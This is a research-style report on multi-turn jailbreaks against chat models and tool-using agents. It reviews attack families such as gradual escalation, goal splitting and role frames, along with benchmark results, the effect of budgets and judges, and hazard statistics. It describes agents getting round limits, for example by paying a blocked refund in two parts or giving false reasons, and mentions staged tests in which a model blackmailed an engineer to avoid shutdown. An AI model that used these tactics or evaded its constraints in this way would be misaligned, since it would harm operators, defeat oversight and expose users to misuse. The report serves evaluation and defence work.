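# Multi-turn jailbreaks: how language models and agents behave under repeated requests, refusals and constraints

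## What turns, refusals and constraints are

A language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, and chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude present the continuation as one side of a dialogue. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A reply that declines is a refusal, and an input that gets the model to comply with such a request is a jailbreak. A multi-turn jailbreak does this over several messages. Testers have mostly looked for jailbreaks by sending one message and reading one reply, but real users ask again, argue and change the subject. Many products also now run the model as an agent, with tools that turn its outputs into actions.

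For example, an online shop might run a customer-service agent that can look up orders and pay refunds of up to $100. A customer asks for $180 back for a coat, and the agent declines. The customer may then ask again, more insistently or with a better story. Or the agent may try to pay the $180 and get an error from the payment system. This report is about what happens after such a refusal or error.

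### The history

A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. Between turns the model keeps no memory. Its parameters, the numbers that training has set, stay the same throughout a conversation, so all it has to go on is the text it receives. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, accordingly tells them to send the full conversation with every request. (In a newer option, still in beta, Anthropic's server stores the conversation. That changes who holds the record and leaves the model just as dependent on it.) In symbols:

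r_t = M(H_(t−1) joined with p_t)

Here p_t is the user's message at turn t, M is the model, r_t is its reply, and H_(t−1) is the history of everything before turn t. Adding p_t and r_t to H_(t−1) gives the new history, H_t. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, uses nearly the same notation. M's output is usually partly random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

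The model therefore receives its own earlier words as input. By the customer's third message, the refund agent's input includes its first refusal and whatever it wrote in between, perhaps a sentence agreeing that the coat does sound defective. Zhang and colleagues describe early turns of this kind, in which the model accepts parts of a framing and a later refusal becomes less likely. An earlier refusal in the history may well make a later one more likely. Experiments can test which effect is stronger, and they are easy to run because, as Anthropic notes, the earlier assistant messages in a request need not come from Claude. A researcher can add a refusal to the history, or remove one, and compare the replies that follow.

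Longer conversations carry more risk even when the user has no particular skill. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model that has not yet given in has at least a chance p of doing so at each turn, the chance that it gives in within T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. If p is 2 percent, that chance is at least 18 percent over ten turns and 64 percent over fifty. The result depends on p being a minimum at every turn, and there is no such minimum for a model that becomes less likely to give in with each refusal. A user who steers the conversation well raises p along the way.

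### How models learn to refuse

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which gives it language and knowledge but does not reliably teach it to refuse. Refusal mostly comes from later stages of training. The developers of the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) fine-tuned it on example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it produces itself. The larger version scored 64.8 on a set of safety tests after fine-tuning and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. When the developers ran reinforcement learning for about three times as long, the score rose to 83.6.

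Li, Li and colleagues describe refusal training data in which each item holds a harmful request, a preferred answer that is safe, and a rejected answer. For a request to forge a shop receipt, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one provides help. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of the model before this stage. Each request appears alone, without earlier replies by the model.

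WildJailbreak, a public data set, also uses single prompts. According to *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), the data set's makers had GPT-4 write 50,050 harmful prompts in 13 risk categories. They then produced disguised versions of these prompts and, after filtering, paired 82,728 of them with the refusals to the original prompts. They also added harmless prompts that sound alarming, to counter over-refusal (declining legitimate requests).

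The training loss depends only on the prompts in the data set. *TRACE* proves that two models can therefore have the same loss even if one stays safe through a whole conversation and the other fails at every turn. The proof concerns what the loss guarantees and does not predict how any real model will behave. The paper also gives conditions under which training on single requests does limit the risk in conversations, roughly that the risky moments must resemble ones the training covered. Its method, which uses only single requests, cut the average success of seven multi-turn attacks by nearly half compared with earlier methods. Still, safety learned from single requests does not reliably carry over to conversations in practice. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text, and reports that those aligned on single turns looked safe in static tests but lost much of that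 safety once context accumulated.

Tool use was another gap in refusal training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude 4's training environments for harmlessness were chats without tool calls. Anthropic later added tool definitions to those environments, though the users' requests did not need them, and the model's harmful acts in staged dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, became substantially rarer. Text-only chat therefore describes the refusal training of earlier models better than that of the newest ones.

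### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop with tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program puts the user's message into the prompt and queries the model. If the model produces a tool call, a structured output that names a tool and what to do with it, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model instead writes a message to the user, which ends the turn.

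One turn can thus hold many steps, a step being one action and its result. Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls as a possibility. For the refund agent a turn might run as follows: the customer's message arrives, the model calls the order database, reads that the coat cost $180, calls the refund tool, reads an error, and writes to the customer. If a_1 to a_k are the actions so far and o_1 to o_k their results, the next output is

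a_(k+1) = M(H_(t−1) joined with p_t, a_1, o_1, …, a_k, o_k)

The formula is the same as before with the gaps filled in, but most of the new text no longer comes from the user. Over a long run, the original request becomes a small part of what the model reads. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) calls this context dilution and gives it as one reason why tool use weakened refusals in its tests. Repeating the request to the model before its final answer restored some of the lost refusals.

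Every model has a maximum input length, so the prompt cannot grow indefinitely. When a conversation passes a set size, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a procedure known as compaction. The model then receives a rule the user typed early on only to the extent that the shorter version preserves it.

A model can also learn to refuse requests in text without learning to refuse them when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call.

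### Where constraints come from

A constraint is any rule on what a model may do, and it can come from training, from an instruction or from the environment. If a customer asks the refund agent to forge a receipt, its training makes it decline. The agent's $100 limit is an instruction if the shop has written it into the text that the model reads at the start, and an environmental block if the payment system rejects every larger refund, whatever the model writes.

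Training gives a model a tendency that can fail in an unfamiliar conversation. An instruction is part of the history like any other text, though developers try to give it more weight. Bolin lists the order of priority in OpenAI's interface as system messages, developer messages, user messages and, last, the model's own earlier messages. Nothing in the loop forces the model to follow that ranking. A block works whether or not the model complies, but it restricts only the tool or action it is applied to. For example, a limit on the refund tool does not stop the model from issuing store credit through a separate tool.

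The same rule often exists both as an instruction and as a block, and the two can differ. For example, Codex opens each conversation with an instruction that describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask for permission. The block is a sandbox that confines the commands, but it covers only the command tool that comes with Codex. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

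The word "refusal" can also refer to a block. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes text in which Claude itself declines from a block imposed by a classifier, a component that checks the output for policy violations as it streams. The interface labels the classifier's block a refusal. The guide warns developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, because leaving that turn in the conversation leads to further refusals. Anyone who counts refusals in a log has to know which kind the log contains.

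### Two directions of pressure

Pressure on a constraint can come from the user. The customer repeats the request, mentions a sick child, and claims that a manager has already agreed. All of this reaches the model through p_t. The test is whether a model that refuses at turn 1 still refuses at turn 8. Nearly all the work on multi-turn jailbreaks studies pressure from the user.

The agent can also push against a limit without any pressure from the user. Suppose the refund call for $180 returns an error and nobody says anything further. The agent may stop and tell the customer, ask a supervisor, give the customer a false reason, or pay $90 twice. The user has not attacked anything and may not know that a limit exists. The agent continues because its task is unfinished and its loop is designed for persistence. In Bolin's account, the model can use the new information in a tool result to try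 again, which is what a shop wants when the order database times out. But a denied permission also arrives as a tool result, and the agent has to recognize that it shouldn't try to get around it as it would a timeout.

The distinction affects what a study can show, because a model that keeps refusing a pleading customer may still split a payment when it gets an error message and no one is urging it on. The reverse is also possible. The two situations can also occur together, as when a customer urges an agent to continue just after the payment system has stopped it.

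### From single prompts to conversations and agents

Early jailbreaks were single prompts that people wrote by hand, and automated search for such prompts came next. HarmBench, a benchmark from 2024 with 510 harmful behaviours and 18 attack methods, gave this work a common standard. Tests of whole conversations followed. *Defensive M2S* (2026) mentions CoSafe (2024), in which a harmful request hides behind words that point back to an earlier message, and SafeDialBench (2025), with 4,053 dialogues. Tests that score actions came with the spread of agents, and the matched requests of Gupta and colleagues are a recent case. Multi-turn jailbreaks themselves fall into a few broad families, which often overlap:

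- Gradual escalation: each message asks for slightly more than the last and builds on the reply to it.
- Splitting a goal into parts: the user asks for pieces that look harmless one by one and puts them together.
- A sustained role: the user sets up a character or a fictional frame early on and keeps the model inside it.

In *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by how the attacker arranges the harmful aim. They also include attacks that change approach after a refusal or run several conversations in parallel. Defenders can use this scheme to work out how much they have to read. A single message may not reveal the harmful aim even when the whole conversation does. If the attacker spreads the parts over separate conversations, even the complete history of one of them is not enough.

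### Attack success rate, judge and budget

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the number of harmful tasks the model ends up carrying out divided by the number in the test. If 40 testers ask the refund agent for more than $100 and 10 get it, the rate is 25 percent. The rate depends on two choices the tester makes.

The judge decides what counts as success, and may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. A rule that flags any single refund above $100 is easy to apply and consistent, but it misses an agent that pays $90 twice. A judge that reads the whole trajectory, the full sequence of messages and actions, would catch this. Language models used as judges also disagree about partial answers.

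The budget is the number of turns, retries and separate plans that the test allows the attacker. In the formal definition of Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the judge's score reaches a set threshold at any turn within the budget, so a larger budget can only help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues show how much the budget and the judging affect the result. They ran one published attack against GPT-5 and got a success rate of 81 percent with the attack's own judge and a generous budget, 46 percent with a tight budget, and 21 percent with the generous budget when three judges had to agree.

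Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) avoids comparing them. It recommends that reports of multi-turn tests state the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation resets between trials, whether the attacker can see hidden policy signals, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

A low rate of unsafe actions can also be misleading, because an agent can achieve it by doing very little. A refund agent that never issues refunds would score perfectly but be useless to the shop. Gupta and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Command R, which made the fewest unsafe tool calls of the five models they tested. It called a tool on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe, and it was also slow to use tools for harmless requests.

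## Chat models tested over one turn and over many

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chat assistant to forge a receipt. The assistant declines. The customer keeps asking in new ways, and the assistant writes the receipt after the eighth message. The earlier turns may have weakened the refusal. But the customer also had eight chances, and sending one message in each of eight new conversations might have worked just as often.

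The best defence depends on why multi-turn attacks succeed. If the conversation history weakens refusals, developers need training data with long conversations and filters that read whole conversations. If extra attempts explain most of the successes, it would help to limit how often one person can try, and better training on single requests should also help in long conversations. A clean test would give one attacker the same number of messages twice, once in a single conversation and once spread over separate ones, and use the same judge for both. Most published comparisons change something else along with the number of turns.

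### Human testers against single-turn defences

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to try defences that had mostly been tested against automated single-message attacks. The red teamers chatted with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and tried to get them to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and a second or third person sometimes started over when an attempt failed. A success counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o accepted it.

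| Defence | Human testers, success (%) | Six automated attacks combined, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0.0 |

The study became known for human success rates above 70 percent against defences with reported single-digit rates for automated attacks. That description fits LAT, where no single automated attack succeeded on more than 6 percent of requests, and CYGNET. It fits less well for RR, where the human testers failed on nearly half the requests, and for DERTA, where the automated attacks had already succeeded on most of them. CYGNET's reported rate of zero for automated attacks comes from its developers' own tests, which may have given the model different instructions, and Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the human figure.

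About 92 percent of the human successes took more than one turn, but this is weak evidence that extra turns weaken refusals, because people who may send as many messages as they like will usually send more than one. The researchers did not test people limited to a single message, though they suggest doing so in future work. The human attacks also had more time, several people and a choice of three randomness settings. Some testers mention restarting a conversation or going back to an earlier point in it, so the human figures include retries. Two of the automated attacks had a different advantage, since they used the model's internal values, which the testers could not see. Lenient grading does not explain the gap between human and automated attacks, because GPT-4o rejected between 6 and 12 percent of the conversations that the human reviewers had accepted.

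The testers' comments in an optional survey also suggest that extra turns don't always help the attacker. With RR, one gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation. Testers of LAT reported that once the model had refused something harmful, it kept refusing, even on harmless questions. One tester of DERTA, however, managed to talk the model back into being helpful. These are impressions from a few people, but they fit the possibility that a refusal earlier in the conversation makes the next one more likely, at least in some models.

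After removing sensitive material, the researchers published 537 of the successful conversations as a data set called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It holds 2,912 messages, or a little over five per conversation. The study gave good reason to distrust defences tested only on single messages, but it could not separate the effect of multiple turns from the effect of a skilled person with half an hour to work.

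### The same requests at one turn and at six

Automated conversations can remove the human tester from the comparison. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 10,389 conversations, each with two to six user messages, that cover 2,665 distinct harmful requests. Language models wrote most of the conversations, and the researchers repeatedly retrained these models on the conversations that had worked. The user messages are fixed in advance, so they do not respond to the tested model's replies.

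For comparison, the researchers had a different attack model, ADV-LLM, write single-message versions of the same harmful requests, and they tried each version once. The multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than the single messages, and the gap grew with the number of turns. From the requests used in the six-turn conversations, the researchers picked out the five categories in which single messages had worked least well. In one of those categories, the success rate was 44.8 percentage points higher with six turns than with a single message.

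Several choices push that number up. It is the largest rise among five categories, which were chosen because they had the lowest single-turn rates. Some of those rates were probably low by chance, and categories chosen for low rates tend to have higher rates when measured again.

The selection of the conversations matters more. Song and colleagues tried each generated conversation on four open models and kept it only if it succeeded in at least 75 percent of the combinations of model and judge. They rewrote some that narrowly failed and tested them again. The paper describes no such filter for the single messages, which were also written by a different attack model. The comparison therefore very likely overstates the rise, but the filter alone can't explain all of it, since the conversations also worked on models not used in the selection.

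A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a better idea of what turns add without the filter. Song and colleagues took 50 harmful requests unlike those in their collection and had their trained models turn them into conversations. They compared these with the original single-message requests:

| Tested model | One message (%) | 2–6 turns (%) | 7–10 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
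| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

Here two to six turns raise the success rate by between 3 and 13 percentage points. Seven or more turns add little for two of the models and lower the rate for Llama. With 50 requests, a rate of 8 percent means four successes, so the differences between models are not very reliable. The modest gains may not come from the extra turns alone, because the single messages are plain requests, while the conversations were written by models trained to write successful attacks. A fairer baseline would have had the same models write their best single message.

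The automated judges also make the results less certain. When people checked a sample of the replies, a GPT-based judge agreed with them on only 13 to 14 percent of the replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, agreed with people on at least 77 percent for every model, but it marked more than half of the harmless replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3 as harmful. Such errors could make longer conversations look more successful as attacks than they are, if replies late in a conversation stay close to a harmful subject without giving real help.

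### What extra attempts achieve by themselves

If one attempt succeeds with a probability of 10 percent and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41

or 41 percent. With ten attempts it is 65 percent. The formula has the same form as the one for turns in *TRACE*, but here every attempt starts a new conversation, so no history can build up. A study that finds 10 percent for a single message and 41 percent for a five-turn attack has therefore found nothing that four more attempts could not explain.

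In practice, some requests are much easier than others, so attempts are not independent in this way. An average success rate of 10 percent may come from a set in which half the requests succeed 20 percent of the time and the other half never do. Five attempts at each request then raise the rate to only 34 percent. In the extreme case, one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 10 percent however often the attacker tries.

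Song and colleagues ran every scripted conversation up to ten times, which shows where real models fall between these cases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with Llama Guard as the judge, the human-written conversations from MHJ succeeded 40.2 percent of the time on one try, 50.0 percent within five tries and 55.7 percent within ten. If each try had an independent 40.2 percent chance of success, the figure within five would have been 92 percent. The MultiBreak conversations gained more from repetition against Llama 3.1 8B, rising from 68.2 percent on one try to 91.3 percent within five.

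Across the five models in that test, with the same judge, five tries instead of one added 10 to 23 points for both collections. That is at least as much as the 3 to 13 points that turns added for the 50 new requests. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different prompts and start from different levels. Still, repeating an unchanged script is about the easiest thing an attacker can do, so any claim about the effect of turns needs to allow for at least the gain from repetition.

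### Five attacks with the same budget

Multi-turn attacks also differ in how many attempts they take for themselves. Some keep to one conversation. Others abandon a conversation that is going badly and begin again with a new plan, so that a single reported "attack" may contain dozens of exchanges. The effect of budget and judging that Zhang and colleagues found on GPT-5 comes from a larger comparison of five published attacks, on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The generous budget kept each attack's original settings, up to 50 exchanges with the model. The fixed budget allowed ten exchanges in total, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. For Llama 3 70B the results were as follows, with three judges required to agree in the last column:

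| Attack | Generous budget, own judge (%) | Fixed budget, own judge (%) | Fixed budget, three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 97.5 | 84.3 | 40.3 |
| FITD | 92.5 | 92.5 | 28.9 |
| X-Teaming | 89.9 | 69.2 | 59.1 |
| Crescendo | 72.3 | 73.0 | 63.5 |
| ActorBreaker | 59.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |

The ranking of the attacks changes almost completely from the first column to the last. ActorBreaker, which can switch to a new approach when one fails, lost between 20 and 36 points on each of the four models tested when held to the fixed budget, because much of its success had come from searching for an approach that worked. Crescendo, which escalates gradually from harmless beginnings, stayed within about five points of its original rate on every model. FITD's success rate changed little under the fixed budget but varied greatly with the judge.

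The amount of searching explains much of the success of some attacks but very little of Crescendo's. This doesn't show that Crescendo succeeds by weakening refusals, because all five attacks use several turns. The comparison doesn't include an attacker who sends ten separate single messages, which could in principle work at least as well as Crescendo's ten exchanges.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of varying an attack that runs many times. The attacker either prepared a different plan for each run or kept a single plan and relied on randomness to make the runs differ. Both reached similar success rates, and the single plan got there within the first few runs. Repeating one plan with some randomness can therefore achieve much of what elaborate planning does, which supports the view that the number of attempts matters a lot.

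In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the component of Crescendo that writes its messages with the corresponding parts of other attacks, and it succeeded much less often. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that did best under strict conditions, both write each message after reading the model's latest reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. The researchers think adapting to the replies may explain the difference, though the attacks differ in other ways too.

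If they are right, a conversation can help an attacker without weakening the model. Each reply gives the attacker information about what the model will discuss and what it refuses. The attacker could use that information in a new conversation and do just as well. The customer with the forged receipt may have learned in seven turns how to phrase the eighth message. If so, that message would have worked on its own.

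### The discovery curve and the hazard

The success rate after a fixed number of attempts doesn't show how quickly attacks succeed. Two models can have the same final rate even if most successful attacks work on the first attempt against one and only on the tenth against the other. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as death or relapse. The paper tests agents with tools, which completed more harmful work under plans of several turns than under single prompts, but the statistics suit chat models equally well.

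The unit of time is the plan. A plan is one complete approach to a harmful request, and in their tests it can take up to ten turns. The attacker tries up to ten plans, one after another, and stops at the first success. Let S be the number of the first plan that succeeds, with S infinite if none does. The discovery curve is the probability that the attacker has succeeded by plan s:

D(s) = Pr(S ≤ s)

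The hazard is the probability that plan s succeeds, given that all earlier plans failed:

h(s) = Pr(S = s | S ≥ s)

Each determines the other, because an attacker who has found nothing by plan s must have failed at every plan up to that point:

D(s) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(s))

With a constant hazard of 0.2 and a budget of five plans, the first plan succeeds with probability 0.20. The second has a 0.2 chance of success in the remaining 0.80 of cases, which adds 0.16 and brings the cumulative success curve to 0.36. The curve then rises to 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67 with the third, fourth and fifth plans.

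To compare models by one number, Talokar and colleagues add up the values of the curve. They call the sum Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, or RMJD:

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(s_max)

In the example, RMJD is 2.31 out of a possible 5. This is the average number of plans remaining when a request succeeds, counting the successful plan, with requests that never succeed counted as zero. A request that first succeeds at plan 2 contributes four, because it counts toward the sum at plans 2, 3, 4 and 5. With the same final success rate of 67 percent, RMJD would be 3.36 if all the successful requests had succeeded at the first plan, and 0.67 if they had all succeeded at the fifth.

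RMJD depends on the size of the budget, so values for five plans and for ten are not comparable. Errors by the judge that decides when a plan has succeeded also carry over into RMJD. The curve has one step per plan, so it shows the effect of further attempts but not what happens from turn to turn within a plan.

The hazard helps separate the effect of extra attempts from a change in the model, but it can fall even when the model stays the same. In the repeated runs of MHJ against GPT-4.1-mini, the hazard was 40 percent on the first try. The published rates imply an average of about 4 percent per try for the second to fifth tries and about 2 percent for the next five. Each try began with an empty history, so the model had not become more careful. The hazard fell because the easy conversations succeeded early and dropped out, leaving the hard ones.

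The same effect occurs when the hazard is measured by turn within a conversation. The hazard should fall as the easy requests drop out, even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. A hazard that holds steady or rises would suggest that something else is helping the attacker. The model's refusals might be weakening, the attacker might be learning more, or the hazard might reflect that the openly harmful request comes at the end of a gradual attack.

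### Recent models over five and ten turns

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) reports results for newer models. It tested six models on 159 HarmBench requests, using five-turn versions of two attacks described above, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker. GPT-4o scored the responses on a five-point scale, and only the highest score counted as a success. Under X-Teaming, the success rate was 13.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 46.5 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Under ActorBreaker, the rates were 8.2 and 26.4 percent, respectively.

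The researchers then let the unsuccessful conversations run for up to five more turns. With the full history left in place, X-Teaming's total rose to 22.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 54.7 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Dividing the new successes by the conversations that had still not succeeded gives the hazard for the second block of five turns:

| Tested model | X-Teaming, turns 1–5 (%) | X-Teaming, turns 6–10, of those remaining (%) | ActorBreaker, turns 1–5 (%) | ActorBreaker, turns 6–10, of those remaining (%) |
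|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5 | 52 | 32.7 | 33 |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.9 | 41 | 37.1 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5 | 15 | 26.4 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9 | 13 | 11.3 | 5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1 | 4 | 13.2 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8 | 10 | 8.2 | 8 |

Under X-Teaming the hazard fell for every model, as one would expect if the easy requests succeeded first and the longer history did little to help. Under ActorBreaker it stayed nearly level for five of the six models, although the remaining requests were presumably harder. Something seems to have offset the added difficulty, but the figures can't show whether it was the history or the attack's use of what it had learned.

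X-Teaming's success rate differed much more between models than between five turns and ten. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna after ten turns was still well below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash after five. A low rate after five turns does not mean an attacker has run out of options, since GPT-5.6 Luna complied with another 8 percent of the requests when the conversations continued. Without a single-message rate for the same models and requests, it is impossible to tell how much of the success in the first five turns depended on using more than one turn.

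### Replaying only the later messages

In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues test how much of a successful conversation an attacker needs to repeat after finding the right messages. They remove some of the attacker's messages from the beginning of a finished conversation and send the rest, word for word, in a new one, where the model writes new replies. If the judge's score is as high as before, within a small tolerance, the removed messages were not needed to reproduce the result.

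Suppose the receipt took five messages. The researchers would send the fifth message alone, then the fourth and fifth, and so on up to all five. The effective horizon is the length of the shortest ending that works:

H = the smallest k for which v_k ≥ v − ε

Here v is the judge's score in the original conversation, v_k is the score when only the last k messages are sent, and ε is the tolerance. If the last two messages of a five-message conversation are enough, the effective horizon H is 2, and its ratio to the original length is 0.4. If even the complete sequence is not enough, and no shorter ending is either, H is undefined.

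The ratio averaged 0.51, or between two and three messages out of five, across 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B. Conversations of three and four turns gave similar ratios, and so did a second attack method on a smaller Llama model. In two-turn conversations, where the ratio can only be 0.5 or 1, it averaged 0.73 and 0.68 for the two methods, so the last message alone was enough in 54 and 64 percent of cases, respectively. The effect also appeared in failed attacks, when the researchers measured how much history was needed to reach the conversation's highest score again.

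In those two-turn conversations, the last message was in effect a single-turn jailbreak. The first turn probably didn't weaken the model's resistance, and at most helped the attacker find that message. For the longer attacks, the result shows that compliance doesn't usually depend on keeping the whole conversation, including every early concession by the model, in the context. A defence that only disrupts the beginning of a conversation may therefore do little against an attacker who has kept the later messages.

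Conversation history still matters. If the last message alone were generally enough, the ratio for a five-turn attack would be near 0.2. It was 0.51, so attacks needed one or two messages before the last one on average. The wording of later messages may also include parts of the earlier conversation. Wei and colleagues point out that recovering an attack is different from discovering it. The discarded turns may have led the attacker to the ones that worked.

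Chance probably makes the horizon seem somewhat shorter than it is, because the horizon is defined by the shortest version of an attack that works. Each shortened version is a fresh attempt with new replies, and a five-turn attack has four of them. If each had a 20 percent chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed 59 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates. Requiring each shortened version to succeed in most of, say, ten replays would show how much of the shortening remains.

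Removing the early messages in the replay also removes the model's replies to them and changes its later replies. The replay can therefore show that a shorter conversation is enough to make the model comply, but not which part of the remaining history is responsible. To find that out, researchers need to keep the final request the same and replace the history before it.

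## Agents with tools tested over many turns

Earlier turns in a chat leave only text, but an agent's earlier turns may also have changed something outside the conversation. For example, the refund agent gets around its $100 limit by paying $90 twice.

Tests with tools also have more possible outcomes. An agent can call a forbidden tool and then write a refusal, or agree to a request and call no tool. It can also attempt a call and fail because the tool returns an error or the agent fills in the fields wrongly. Studies differ in which of these outcomes they count as a successful attack.

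### Harm made of harmless calls

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 483 chains of two to six tool calls in simulated environments, such as a bank or an office workspace. Each call looks harmless by itself, and the harm becomes apparent only at the last one. A language model plans each chain, runs it in the environment and repairs any call that fails. Another model writes ordinary-sounding user messages to go with the early calls. The tested agent then receives a conversation in which those early calls have already happened, and an attacker has up to three more turns to get it to make the last one. Most of the eight models tested, including GPT-4.1, made the last call in more than 90 percent of the cases.

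The researchers wrote the early calls into the history, so the tested agents did not choose them. An agent that made every call in the chain itself might have stopped sooner. GPT-4.1 was one of the tested agents, but it also planned the chains, played the attacker and judged the outcome. In some cases a careful human assistant might have made the last call too, since an honest user could plausibly have sent the same messages.

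Still, the cases show why a filter that checks one message or one tool call at a time finds little. The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence of how much an attacker gains by spreading a goal over several messages. To measure that gain, researchers also need to give agents the same goal in a single message.

### The same goal at once and over several turns

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Unsafer in Many Turns*. Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, has 365 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser, a command terminal, a file system, a PostgreSQL database or the note-taking application Notion. Most of the tasks come from earlier benchmarks, in which the user gives the whole task in one message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each task as a conversation with the same goal. The conversations have two to seven user messages, 3.19 on average, and the messages do not depend on the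 agent's replies.

GPT-4.1 classified the task in each run as completed, refused or failed, based on the run's trajectory. All six models tested completed a larger share of tasks in conversation, with an average increase of 16 percentage points. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 27.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

DeepSeek already completed about 80 percent of the tasks when it received them in one message, so its rate could rise by at most 20 points, and its smaller rise doesn't make it the safer model. Claude's rate rose from 44.7 to 72 percent. As a share of the largest possible rise, the two increases are similar, at 44 percent for DeepSeek and 49 percent for Claude. GPT-5.2 went from about 37 to 51 percent, which is 22 percent of its largest possible rise, and it was clearly the hardest of these three to misuse in conversation.

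Claude's rise came almost entirely from fewer refusals. It refused 43.6 percent of the single messages and about 15 percent of the conversations, while the share of failed runs hardly changed. Across all six models, 302 of the 2,190 multi-turn runs ended in neither completion nor refusal. The researchers classified 74 percent of these failures as technical, such as malformed tool calls. An agent that fails in this way has not shown caution, and a more capable agent might have completed the same task. Success rates on such benchmarks therefore depend on skill as well as safety, and counting every incomplete task as a safe outcome makes less capable agents look safer than they are.

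The judge, GPT-4.1, seems reliable enough for differences of this size. Li, Yu and colleagues checked 309 runs that it had marked as completed. A keyword rule matched 95.15 percent of these verdicts, and human reviewers agreed with 93.53 percent. The reviewers rejected slightly more of the multi-turn verdicts than of the single-turn ones. If the reviewers are right, the judge overstates Claude's rise by about three points. The check covered only runs marked as completed, so it can't measure how many harmful runs the judge missed.

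The results depended more on the choice of tasks than on the run. On a subset of 100 tasks, Claude completed 43.3 percent from single messages and 88.0 percent in conversation, averaged over three runs. That is a rise of 45 points, compared with 27 on the full set, while repeated runs differed by only a few points. Success in conversation also varied by tool. Averaged over the models, it ranged from 64.4 percent with Notion, which has only 15 tasks, to 78.8 percent with the file system. The terminal had the largest rise from single messages to conversation, 28.8 points, perhaps because users can combine its commands freely.

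### Turns or disguise

MT-AgentRisk avoids one problem of the chat studies because it runs each task only once as a single message and once as a conversation, without restarts. Extra attempts therefore can't explain the rise. But when Claude rewrote the tasks as conversations, it often disguised the goal as well as dividing the task. In about 70 percent of the conversations, the harmful goal stays whole and the agent reaches it through an added layer of indirection. A user could disguise a goal in the same way within a single message. MT-AgentRisk doesn't test this by combining all the messages of a conversation into one. If agents complied nearly as often with the combined message, the disguise would explain more of the rise than the turns.

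A smaller experiment by Li, Yu and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 70 tasks, comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. They lengthened conversations either by having a language model split a task into more messages, up to ten, or by keeping the original messages and inserting simple, unrelated tasks between them. Success rose with the number of turns in both cases, and it was consistently higher when the model had split the task further.

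The inserted tasks are the more informative case because the harmful messages and their order stay the same, so a better disguise can't explain the higher success rate. The insertions put more unrelated text between the parts of the harmful task and give the agent a longer record of doing what the user asks. Either might make the agent more likely to comply, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The result also comes from one model and a modest number of tasks.

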